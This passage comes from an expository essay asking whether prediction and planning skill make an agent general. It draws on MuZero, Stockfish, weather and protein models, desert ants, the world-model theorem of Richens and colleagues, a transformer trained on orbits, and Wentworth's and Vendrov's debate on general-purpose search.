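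MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games from screen images. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It beat the human tester in 51 games and did much worse in the other six. Three of those six appear below, with Ms. Pac-Man for comparison.

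| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 243,401 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |

MuZero failed at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. An agent that never scores can predict its rewards perfectly by expecting zero every time, but this gives it no reason to prefer one plan to another. So a planner can fail at an unusual task even within its own domain.

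MuZero also had to be trained separately for each Atari game, on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Chollet's measure of intelligence would heavily penalise needing this much experience. The method does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

Chess programs have improved since then without gaining abilities outside chess. The Stockfish project describes version 18 as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and able to search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that the program won the final of the leading engine championship's January–April 2026 season by 59 points to 41.

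Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale of playing strength, according to its release notes. By the usual formula, a 44-point lead should give the new version about 56% of the points in a match between the two. Some of the improvement comes from new network inputs that describe pairs of pawns and are useful only for chess. If a user enters an invalid board position, the program prints an error message and shuts down.

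### Weather and proteins

Weather models make predictions without having to choose actions. Conventional models use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, while newer ones learn from records of past weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the newer models, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run operationally since 25 February 2025.

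AIFS predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It repeats this step, using its own output as input, until the forecast covers many days. When ECMWF put the model into service, it reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20%.

The network was trained by reducing its average squared error on decades of past weather, which can favor forecasts of weather that will never happen. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 20 mm of rain on town A or on town B. Forecasting 10 mm for both gives a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200 whatever happens. Forecasting 20 mm for A alone gives an error of 0 half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, an average of 400. The blurred forecast of 10 mm for both scores better, although neither town will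 get 10 mm.

Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how likely each outcome is. They make a physics-based ensemble by running a model several times from different starting conditions. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles with machine learning. The company reported that GenCast did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that GenCast's skill is "comparable" with that of ECMWF's system. Both descriptions can be right, because GenCast could do better on most measures by only small margins.

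AIFS can forecast only the atmospheric and surface variables it was built for, and it depends on conventional meteorology even for those, because its starting state comes from a system that combines observations with a physics-based forecast. Moldovan and colleagues added limits that keep its outputs physically possible, for example by ruling out negative rainfall, and these substantially improved its rain forecasts. So a network can learn to forecast rain well without fully learning that rainfall cannot be negative.

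AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and outputs a position for each atom and an estimate of its own accuracy. Its training examples were shapes that laboratories had already determined. In a blind contest in 2020, the typical error in its predicted protein backbones was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

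AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins that have no fixed shape or switch between several, and it does not reliably predict the effects of a single mutation. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, but it is still limited to molecular structure. Like the weather models, AlphaFold predicts without planning, so a chemist has to decide which protein to examine and what to do with the answer.

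### Ants and nutcrackers

Desert ants evolved their ability to navigate, and unlike a weather model, an ant has to act on its estimates. Ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food along winding routes and then head directly for the nest. They do this by path integration, which *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* defines as keeping a continually updated record of one's direction and distance from the start of a journey. The ants judge direction from light in the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from a kind of step counting and the apparent movement of their surroundings.

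If each stretch of the journey has length *dᵢ* and compass direction *θᵢ*, the route home is

−(Σ *dᵢ* cos *θᵢ*, Σ *dᵢ* sin *θᵢ*).

An ant that has gone 30 m east and then 40 m north should run 50 m, about 37 degrees west of south, to get back to its nest. Natural selection presumably favoured ants that got this right, since the salt pans where some of them live have few landmarks and the nest entrance is hard to see.

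Researchers can make this system fail by moving the ant. In *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, they put biscuit crumbs 10 m from a nest in Tunisia, caught ants at the crumbs and released them about 100 m away. Each ant, given a crumb to carry, immediately ran the 10 m that would have taken it home from where it was caught, and ended up at least about 80 m from the nest.

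*Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* describes a more detailed version of the experiment, in which ants had about 8 m, 4 m or nothing left of their journey home when researchers moved them. Ants with more of the journey left ran farther before starting to wander as if searching, which is good evidence that they were following a stored distance. But how far they ran also depended on experience. Among ants with some distance left, those that knew the original route ran less far than newcomers.

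The stored route has only two dimensions. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that ants walking over hills still judge the horizontal distance home accurately but don't keep a record of height. Two dimensions are enough on a flat salt pan. The ant is better evidence of narrow prediction than of narrow planning, because these experiments don't require it to compare possible routes.

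Researchers disagree about whether an ant's navigation and a person's are the same sort of ability. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two views. Realists hold that ants and people find approximate solutions to one abstract problem of planning a path. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer sees a common problem, and that the ants merely follow chemical gradients. The gradient description doesn't fit path integration, since the displaced ants ran in the direction their journey had set, over ground with no trail. Both sides can still agree that the ant's method works on a salt pan and would do badly in a forest.

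Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, remembers where it has buried food. Oldenburg and colleagues report that it can remember thousands of seed locations, and *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* reports that these can be up to 32 km from the bird's home range.

Balda and Kamil tested whether nutcrackers remember where they store food or just search the kinds of places where they like to hide it. They forced the birds to store food in places they didn't prefer, and the birds still went back to those places, as *Identifying signals of memory from observations of animal movements* recounts. In chickadees, which also store food, damage to a brain region called the hippocampus specifically impaired the ability to recover it, according to *Adding the neuro to cognition*. Remembering locations therefore seems to depend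 on parts of the brain that can fail while other abilities survive.

These experiments show that the nutcracker has a specialised skill, but not that it is a narrow agent. *Adding the neuro to cognition* points out that researchers weren't asking whether food-storing birds were smarter than others. Similarly, the ant's use of path integration doesn't show that it is narrow, since people also use path integration and have many other abilities.

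### Language models

A language model is harder to classify. The first stage of its training trains only one kind of prediction. Given a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training raises the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the same scoring rule rewards an honest weather forecaster.

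Predicting text, however, covers many domains, even though it has the form of a single task. The text includes recipes, mathematical proofs, computer programs, court judgments and records of chess games. These are all strings of tokens, so they share the same kinds of states and actions, but to belong to a single domain they would also need to share regularities. What makes a line of a proof likely has little to do with what makes a chess move likely.

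The total score does not show this variety. Training reduces the sum of *w* × *L* over all domains, where *w* is a domain's share of the training text and *L* is the model's average error in that domain. If 90% of the text is conversation and 10% is chess, reducing the error on conversation by 0.1 improves the total as much as reducing the error on chess by 0.9. A domain absent from the text adds nothing to the sum, so the model improves there only if something it learned in another domain helps.

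Developers can test whether breadth comes from the skill or from what the model predicts by training the same kind of network, with the same rule, on different data. If they train it only on records of chess games, they get a predictor of chess moves. Researchers have trained such specialists on board games, protein sequences and the orbits of planets, and the training rule doesn't make any of them broad.

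A table that records how often each word follows each other word could replace the network and use the same varied text. It would cover every subject in the text but predict badly in all of them. After "The capital of France is", it could only predict whatever usually follows "is". Varied data therefore produces broad skill only if the learner is flexible enough to capture many different regularities. With such a learner, the breadth of the result depends mainly on the data.

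Current language models can't clearly show whether skill at prediction alone makes an agent generally intelligent, because prediction is only the first stage of their training. Developers then reward them for useful answers, correct solutions and completed tasks, and some of their breadth may come from that. Their abilities are also uneven. General models have overtaken specialist systems at some tasks, but several leading ones still play chess at about the level of a casual player and sometimes attempt illegal moves.

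### Acting in the open world

Stockfish is a clear counterexample to the claim that skill at prediction and planning always makes an agent general. AIFS and AlphaFold are equally clear counterexamples for prediction alone. But these systems were chosen as examples because they are narrow, so they provide little evidence about how likely narrowness is. They also work within boundaries that someone else maintains. Stockfish represents chess as a game that nothing beyond the board can affect, and forecasters decide what to do about AIFS's forecasts.

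An agent trying to win an actual chess tournament without help would have to enter, get there, keep its power supply running and deal with an opponent who disputed the result. Small weaknesses outside chess would add up. If the agent met 100 independent surprises and had a 99% chance of coping with each, it would get through all of them only about 37% of the time. A chess program avoids these problems because its operators solve them.

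The desert ant suggests that narrow skills can sometimes be enough even in the open world, since it finds food and gets home without an operator. However, the features of its surroundings that matter for navigation have presumably changed little over many generations, and a colony can survive losing some of its foragers. An agent with a single chance to reach an unusual goal in a changing environment would lack both advantages, and would more often need to predict something that neither its designers nor its ancestors had prepared it for.

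A critic could object that these are not independent predictors or planners, because people or evolution had already solved the hardest part of the problem. Engineers chose AlphaZero's board encoding, rules and reward, and natural selection gave the ant a method suited to salt pans. On this view, the intelligence belongs partly to the designers, who are generally intelligent, and the narrow system is only their tool.

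The objection is right about where the skill came from, but this doesn't change what the finished system can do. Stockfish is planning when it compares possible moves, even though someone else chose the game. MuZero's designers took away most of the knowledge of the rules that AlphaZero had, and each trained player still mastered only one game. This suggests that too much built-in knowledge is not the only reason such systems are narrow.

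Evolution also shaped human brains, which, as Hassabis remarked, went on to invent chess. So an agent can become general even if something else set its original problems. The objection has more force against anyone who expects a narrow agent to find its own problems. Engineers chose a new set of games for MuZero, which cannot choose the next set itself. An ant that researchers move 100 m can search for its nest but cannot work out that someone moved it.

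## Whether an accurate model of the world makes an agent general

AlphaZero had a perfect model of chess and MuZero learned a good one, yet both could only play games. An accurate world model therefore doesn't make an agent general across domains. In the opposite direction, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach enough different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works.

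### The theorem and its conditions

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, there is a fixed probability *P* that the next state will be *s′*. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

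The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals require a sequence of these in a fixed order, and some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes five steps, each of which has to succeed, the goal has a depth of five.

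For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate every *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

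Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. If the agent can handle goals of depth 201 with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42 ÷ 180), or about 0.048. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.046 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 2,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the lever works with probability 0.01, the first agent's error could be slightly more than 0.01, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned that the lever ever works.

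### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent has to pull the lever ten times. It succeeds only if the door opens at most *k* times when it presses button A first, or more than *k* times when it presses button B first. With *P* = 0.3, its chances of success are as follows.

| *k* | Chance after A | Chance after B | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
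| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The best agent switches from B to A when *k* reaches 3. From this, an observer who knows nothing about the lever can infer that it works about three times in ten. An agent with *δ* = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong button would reduce its best chance of success by more than a tenth. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which makes the estimate rougher. The estimate improves with more pulls, but the goal also gets deeper: ten pulls give a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each pull. The observer recovers the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

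The theorem does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. To open the door at the next step, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will pull the lever rather than a rope whether their chances of working are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.2. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with every possible value of *P*. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can put any limit on the probabilities by watching such an agent. In the longer bets, by contrast, the right button depends on how large *P* is as well as on which action is best.

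*General agents need world models*, the conference version, says in its plain-language summary that there is "no capability without understanding". That is too strong, since the one-step agent has a capability and doesn't need to estimate any probability.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, so the method worked on less competent agents than the theorem requires. But these agents worked by estimating the probabilities and planning with them, so the experiment confirms only that an observer can extract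 a model the agent already has. Only the proof supports the claim here that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and a robot can look at it. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Such a robot can sense a chair and turn aside without a map that includes the chair. A later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics often thought he was advocating no representation at all.

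The theorem is a good answer to the strong version of this view. An agent choosing between buttons A and B can't rely on observing the world as it goes along, because it has to commit before the first pull, so it must already have the information. But the theorem doesn't apply to an office robot that has a few fixed goals and can correct its course at every step.

Brooks could also question whether the theorem is about internal models. It shows that an observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show how the agent uses this information, or whether the agent plans with it. An enormous list that paired each goal and situation with an action would pass the test. Whether such a list contains a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term still so ambiguous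 that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't fully see which state they are in. It also shows how little planning the theorem involves. The proof now needs *δ* to be below one half, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always get at least half the best possible chance of success.

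In the partly hidden environment, the best agent in the proof can press a button and then wander at random, because it will eventually come back to the lever and the goal has no deadline. Cifuentes points out that the only reasoning the agent does is to calculate which bet is more likely to succeed, and that it may reach a goal without knowing it. He adds that penalising delay might make the result false. The result certainly fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. So the theorem gives good reason to think that competent agents know the relevant probabilities, but little information about how well they plan.

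### Many goals or many domains

"General" in the title of the theorem means able to reach many goals within one domain, where the states, actions and probabilities are the same for every goal. An agent that could carry out any long list of instructions in one warehouse would qualify, even if it were helpless in the street outside. Stockfish wouldn't qualify, because it pursues only one goal. A chess program that could bring about any sequence of positions a user asked for would come closer, but chess breaks one of the theorem's conditions because pawns can't move backwards.

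Treating the whole world as a single environment would make generality a premise of the theorem, because an agent competent at all the goals in that environment, from cooking dinner to winning at chess, would be general in the ordinary sense. The conclusion would still be only that the agent has a world model. The real world also breaks the theorem's conditions, since an agent that has been destroyed can't get back to its earlier state.

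Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. This takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a barometer's needle always falls when the air pressure does. An agent can use this pattern to predict one from the other without knowing which is the cause. If someone then bends the needle down by hand, only an agent that knows that the pressure moves the needle will expect the pressure to stay the same. But adapting to a bent needle is a much smaller step than moving from predicting the weather to playing chess.

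The converse of the 2025 theorem would be that an accurate world model makes an agent competent at many goals. This is true in principle within one environment, because the model contains the information needed to work out a good plan for any well-defined goal. In practice, the agent also needs a way to find the plan, such as a search algorithm, and enough time to run it. People who have learned the rules of chess know exactly what each move does to the board, but most of them play badly. The model may not help at all outside the environment it describes.

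### A transformer trained on orbits

On a more hopeful version of the converse, a system that predicts one thing very accurately will discover the law behind it and can then answer questions it was never trained on. This hope draws on an example from astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also applies to many other things.

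In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, would make the same advance. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols, and trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion symbols to predict the next one.

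The network's forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not been trained on. Compared with a forecast that every planet would stay where it was, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

Vafa and colleagues then examined how the network extrapolated from a little new information. By Newton's laws, a planet's future depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved, together called the state. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the state, and trained a copy of the network further on each. If the network had organised what it had learned around the state, each copy should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Often the copies did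 not, and they also often made similar predictions for very different states.

They also asked for the force itself. Newton's law gives it as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After further training on correct forces, the network still predicted forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's answers for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

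Three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. Vafa and colleagues gave them the path of a planet and ten correct values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data presumably included Newton's law many times. This was a small test of models from 2025 and is weak evidence about later ones.

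Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several on the moves of 20 million games, and the move each network rated most likely was almost always legal. But when they trained one further to reproduce the board, it often produced a board with pieces on the wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned enough about the board to do its original task, and this partial knowledge was still useful for another. A transformer trained on the moves, then trained further to judge whether black or white had more pieces, was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that learned to do this from scratch.

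### Whether the test was fair

Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse around its sun, and a network could predict all the data by continuing ellipses, without learning Newton's law. Newton could consider tides and falling objects as well as orbits. A few examples of very different kinds of motion may be a better guide to the law than ten million examples of one kind.

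The question about force was also harder than it looks, because the orbit alone doesn't determine the force. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct values from each test orbit, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a new network on ten million pairs of bodies with more similar masses. It did no better, and the formula that fitted its answers had the force shrinking exponentially with distance. The retraining is a fair reply to the objection about mass, but not to the one about variety, because two bodies that circle each other also move in ellipses.

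In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to the 7,000 bins instead. The network starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols and has to learn from the data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the original network and found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its map of space. Without a good map, it could hardly work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them. In a simpler test, they found that when the number of bins doubled, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Making the network's internal representation of each bin larger hardly helped.

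Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added random errors to the training positions so that small mistakes in the network's own forecasts wouldn't build up. The new network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force.

The restriction works because a few recent points are too few to fit an ellipse reliably but enough to apply Newton's law. Over a short time Δ*t*,

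next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

A planet moves on a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units that make its acceleration 1 towards the sun. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without any force, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) over the next 0.2 time units. The acceleration subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

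These results show that Vafa and colleagues' network failed partly because of how they presented the data, and that a transformer can learn a force law from orbits. The results also support the original paper's main point, since two networks can both predict orbits accurately while only one represents the force. The length of the network's memory determined which kind of model it learned, and Liu and colleagues chose a short memory knowing that Newton's equation needs only the recent past.

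A network that predicts planets' positions by continuing their ellipses has an excellent world model by Richens and colleagues' definition, because it predicts the next state almost perfectly. But an agent can change its own path. If a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its old ellipse, and a network that fits a curve to the whole earlier path will at first predict the wrong path. A network that calculates the force from the latest positions can adjust within a few steps, and a planner could use it to compare different engine burns. An agent that has to reach many goals by its own actions therefore has more reason to represent the underlying law than a system that only observes. Representing that law makes the agent more general only within mechanics, since the law of gravitation doesn't help it predict an opponent's next chess move.

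## Whether one planning method can serve every domain

One procedure might still find good plans for both spacecraft and chess games once it has a model of each. The online essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* sets out two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some methods of prediction and planning work efficiently across real-world domains without being assemblies of narrower methods. The ensemble hypothesis is that any such method is hopelessly slow or doesn't exist, and that a generally competent agent combines many narrow optimisers, each of which finds good solutions in one domain or a few. The essay uses "compact" to mean undivided rather than short, and it doesn't count AIXI as compact despite AIXI's brief definition, presumably because AIXI works by combining every computable hypothesis.

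If the compact hypothesis is true, an agent that gets better at prediction in one domain should get better in many others, including new ones. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a good weather forecaster would have to learn about elections to predict them. According to the essay, AI would improve much faster if the compact hypothesis were true, because each advance would help in every domain.

One commenter pointed out that an ensemble could have a fixed stock of specialists or build a new one whenever it met a new domain. The essay's author had meant the second kind. Suppose such an agent already forecasts weather and traffic, and needs 20 weeks to learn a new subject. Improving the part that builds specialists might cut this to 10 weeks without changing the weather and traffic forecasts. The same commenter noted that even a compact agent would learn many things that are useful in only one domain,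 since knowing particular chess positions doesn't help with Go. So if practising chess fails to improve someone's Go, that doesn't refute the compact hypothesis, because she may have learned more about chess without improving her method.

The essay favours the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition leaves them able to tell faces apart but unable to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. However, these examples concern perception, which evolution has had far longer to specialise than abstract reasoning, and the essay tentatively suggests that people do have some general machinery for planning and for learning new tasks. In people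 born blind, the visual part of the brain takes on other work, such as reading Braille, which suggests that a fairly general learning process produces the specialised parts. Evolution may also have had no route from an ensemble to a compact design, so the brain is weak evidence about what engineers could build.

The essay's other argument is that the more regularity the world contains, the more likely a compact method is to exist. The commenter gave a counterexample. On a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes, an agent gains a great deal from knowing where the spikes are, but it has to find each one separately. A single broad hill covered in random bumps has less to exploit, yet the simple rule of heading for the middle of the hill does about as well as any method can.

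### General-purpose search

John Wentworth (2022) makes the best-developed argument for a general planning method in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He starts from the range of things people can do at short notice. One man he describes had found housing for 13 people in two days, built a prototype of an office, and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. The man had done most of the jobs on his list only once.

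Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning a user can give it a new goal without rebuilding it. It covers only planning, so the agent still has to gather information, build a model and carry out the plan.

With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, too many to check one by one. A planner therefore needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and these seem to be specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, is a good guide for planning a drive but is no use in moderating an online debate. Wentworth answers that heuristics can be narrow even if the method of producing them is general. The method he knows best is relaxation, in which the planner ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem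 that remains, and uses the answer as a guide to the full problem.

In a maze, for example, the planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit, which is easy to calculate. Suppose the start is at (0, 0) and the exit is at (8, 0), in metres. One corridor leads 5 m to an eastern junction at (4, 3), and another leads 5 m to a western junction at (−3, 4). The straight-line distance to the exit is 5 m from the eastern junction and about 11.7 m from the western one. A route through the eastern junction must therefore be at least 5 + 5 = 10 m long, and a route through the western junction at least about 16.7 m, so the planner explores the eastern one first.

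Now the planner restores the walls. From the eastern junction, the only way to the exit is a winding corridor of 9 m, which makes the whole route 14 m. That is longer than the estimate of 10 m but shorter than 16.7 m, so the planner can stop without looking beyond the western junction. If the corridor were 13 m long, the total would be 18 m, and the planner would have to check the western side too. Ignoring walls never makes a route look longer than it is, so this procedure always finds the shortest route. A\* (pronounced "A star"), a standard path-finding algorithm, works this way.

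People seem to do something similar. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries may first consider only time and look for a free hour. She then picks a shop near where she will be. Finally, she remembers the frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day so that she can go straight home, having compared hardly any complete plans.

Wentworth's next premise is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. If time is scarce, finding a free hour is a good first step towards a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. The same few constraints limit many different goals, which he links to instrumental convergence. This premise supports a narrower conclusion than his premise about relaxation does. A heuristic that works for many goals in one environment makes a planner competent at many goals there, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires, but it may be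 useless in another domain.

He also argues that search is recursive. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for a route to Sacramento, which is a search problem with a different goal. A method that accepts any goal can solve this smaller problem by running itself again, which a method built only for Seattle can't do.

Wentworth's last two premises are that a system trained on a wide variety of problems needs breadth to do well, and that training favours compact solutions, because a solution that uses fewer of a network's adjustable numbers leaves the rest free to vary. Suppose a network consisted of ten on–off switches. A program that needs four switches in particular positions works in 64 of the 1,024 possible settings, while one that needs eight works in only 4, so a random setting is 16 times as likely to produce the smaller program. One general search procedure should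 be more compact than a separate routine for every problem, so Wentworth expects varied training to produce it.

In the comments, Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI, added the premise that agents in the real world often face situations for which they can't have memorised a response, and that if failure is fatal, only those that can work out a new plan survive. Wentworth accepted this. It is a better reason to expect generality than compactness is, but it doesn't apply to agents such as Stockfish that never meet such situations.

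Another commenter, Leon Lang, pointed out that the account of relaxation doesn't explain how a planner knows which constraints to ignore. In a maze, for example, the planner can get a useful guide by ignoring the walls, but not by ignoring the location of the exit.

### Whether training favours search

Ivan Vendrov had disputed the premise about compactness a few days earlier, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's numbers to reduce its error. Vendrov accepts that the shortest program for a task is often some kind of search, but a short program can take extremely long to run. The shortest program for sorting cards may be one that shuffles them until they are in order. With ten cards, this takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average.

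A network, by contrast, has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each answer. Vendrov gives the example of 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to compare plans is unavailable for a more sophisticated direct response. He thinks training under these limits may well produce a loose bundle of heuristics instead of a search. He allows for exceptions, such as mazes that change at random, which offer no shortcuts to learn. He also thinks evolution favoured short descriptions more than gradient descent does, because the description of a brain has to fit into a genome.

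Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates before they return the best one. The woman planning her shopping evaluates very few, so she is hardly searching by his definition, but she is a typical example of search by Wentworth's.

After reading Wentworth's reply, Vendrov commented that relaxation was a strong argument and that he now considered it substantially more likely that trained systems would contain something like A\*, despite the computation it requires. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that can run the same component repeatedly, and the transformers of 2022 weren't built to do that. This objection is now weaker, because language models write out long chains of intermediate steps and read them back, which lets them repeat a procedure on a smaller problem.

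He didn't concede the point about compactness. He thought training favours networks whose numbers are small, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. If it did favour short descriptions, he argued, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size, but its performance would collapse at about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a reduction to half was already a lot, and that he had some mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity are roughly equivalent. They didn't settle the matter. Relaxation is a general method either way, but it's still unclear whether ordinary training would discover it.

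### Planners that accept any domain

Engineers have written some general planning methods by hand, rather than relying on training to discover them. A domain-independent planner is a program that accepts any problem written in a formal planning language. The user lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. Here is a simplified description of a delivery problem.

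| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Van at X | Van at Y | Van at X |
| Load at X | Van at X, parcel at X | Parcel in van | Parcel at X |
| Unload at X | Van at X, parcel in van | Parcel at X | Parcel in van |

A van is at a depot, a parcel is in town, and the goal is to get the parcel to the depot. The shortest plan has four actions: drive to town, load the parcel, drive back and unload it. A planner can find this plan without any knowledge of vans, and the same program could solve a sliding-tile puzzle or schedule the machines in a factory.

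Many of these planners produce their own heuristics by relaxation. They ignore the last column, so once a fact is true, it stays true. After driving to town, the van is both in town and still at the depot, and the relaxed plan needs only three actions: drive, load and unload. Three is a slight underestimate, but it gives the planner a rough measure of the distance to the goal. Every description in the language has such a column, so the planner can apply the same relaxation in every domain. This partly answers Lang's objection, because the planner's designer made a single choice, for all domains, about what to ignore, though that choice won't suit every problem equally well.

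The planner is therefore an example of one planning method that works in many domains. But it has only the facts that a user has typed in. If the user leaves out the fact that vans need fuel, the planner will produce a plan that leaves the van stranded, and it has no way to find out why. The simplest planning languages also assume that the starting situation is fully known and that every action has a predictable result, which rules out poker and most conversations.

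The planning method searches for a plan, but nearly all its knowledge of the domain comes from the person who writes the description. Given such descriptions, it can reach many kinds of goals, though it can't plan in a domain that nobody has described. It is therefore general in a weaker sense than a generally intelligent agent, which also has to cope with the unfamiliar. MuZero, by contrast, learns its own model but needs separate training for every game.

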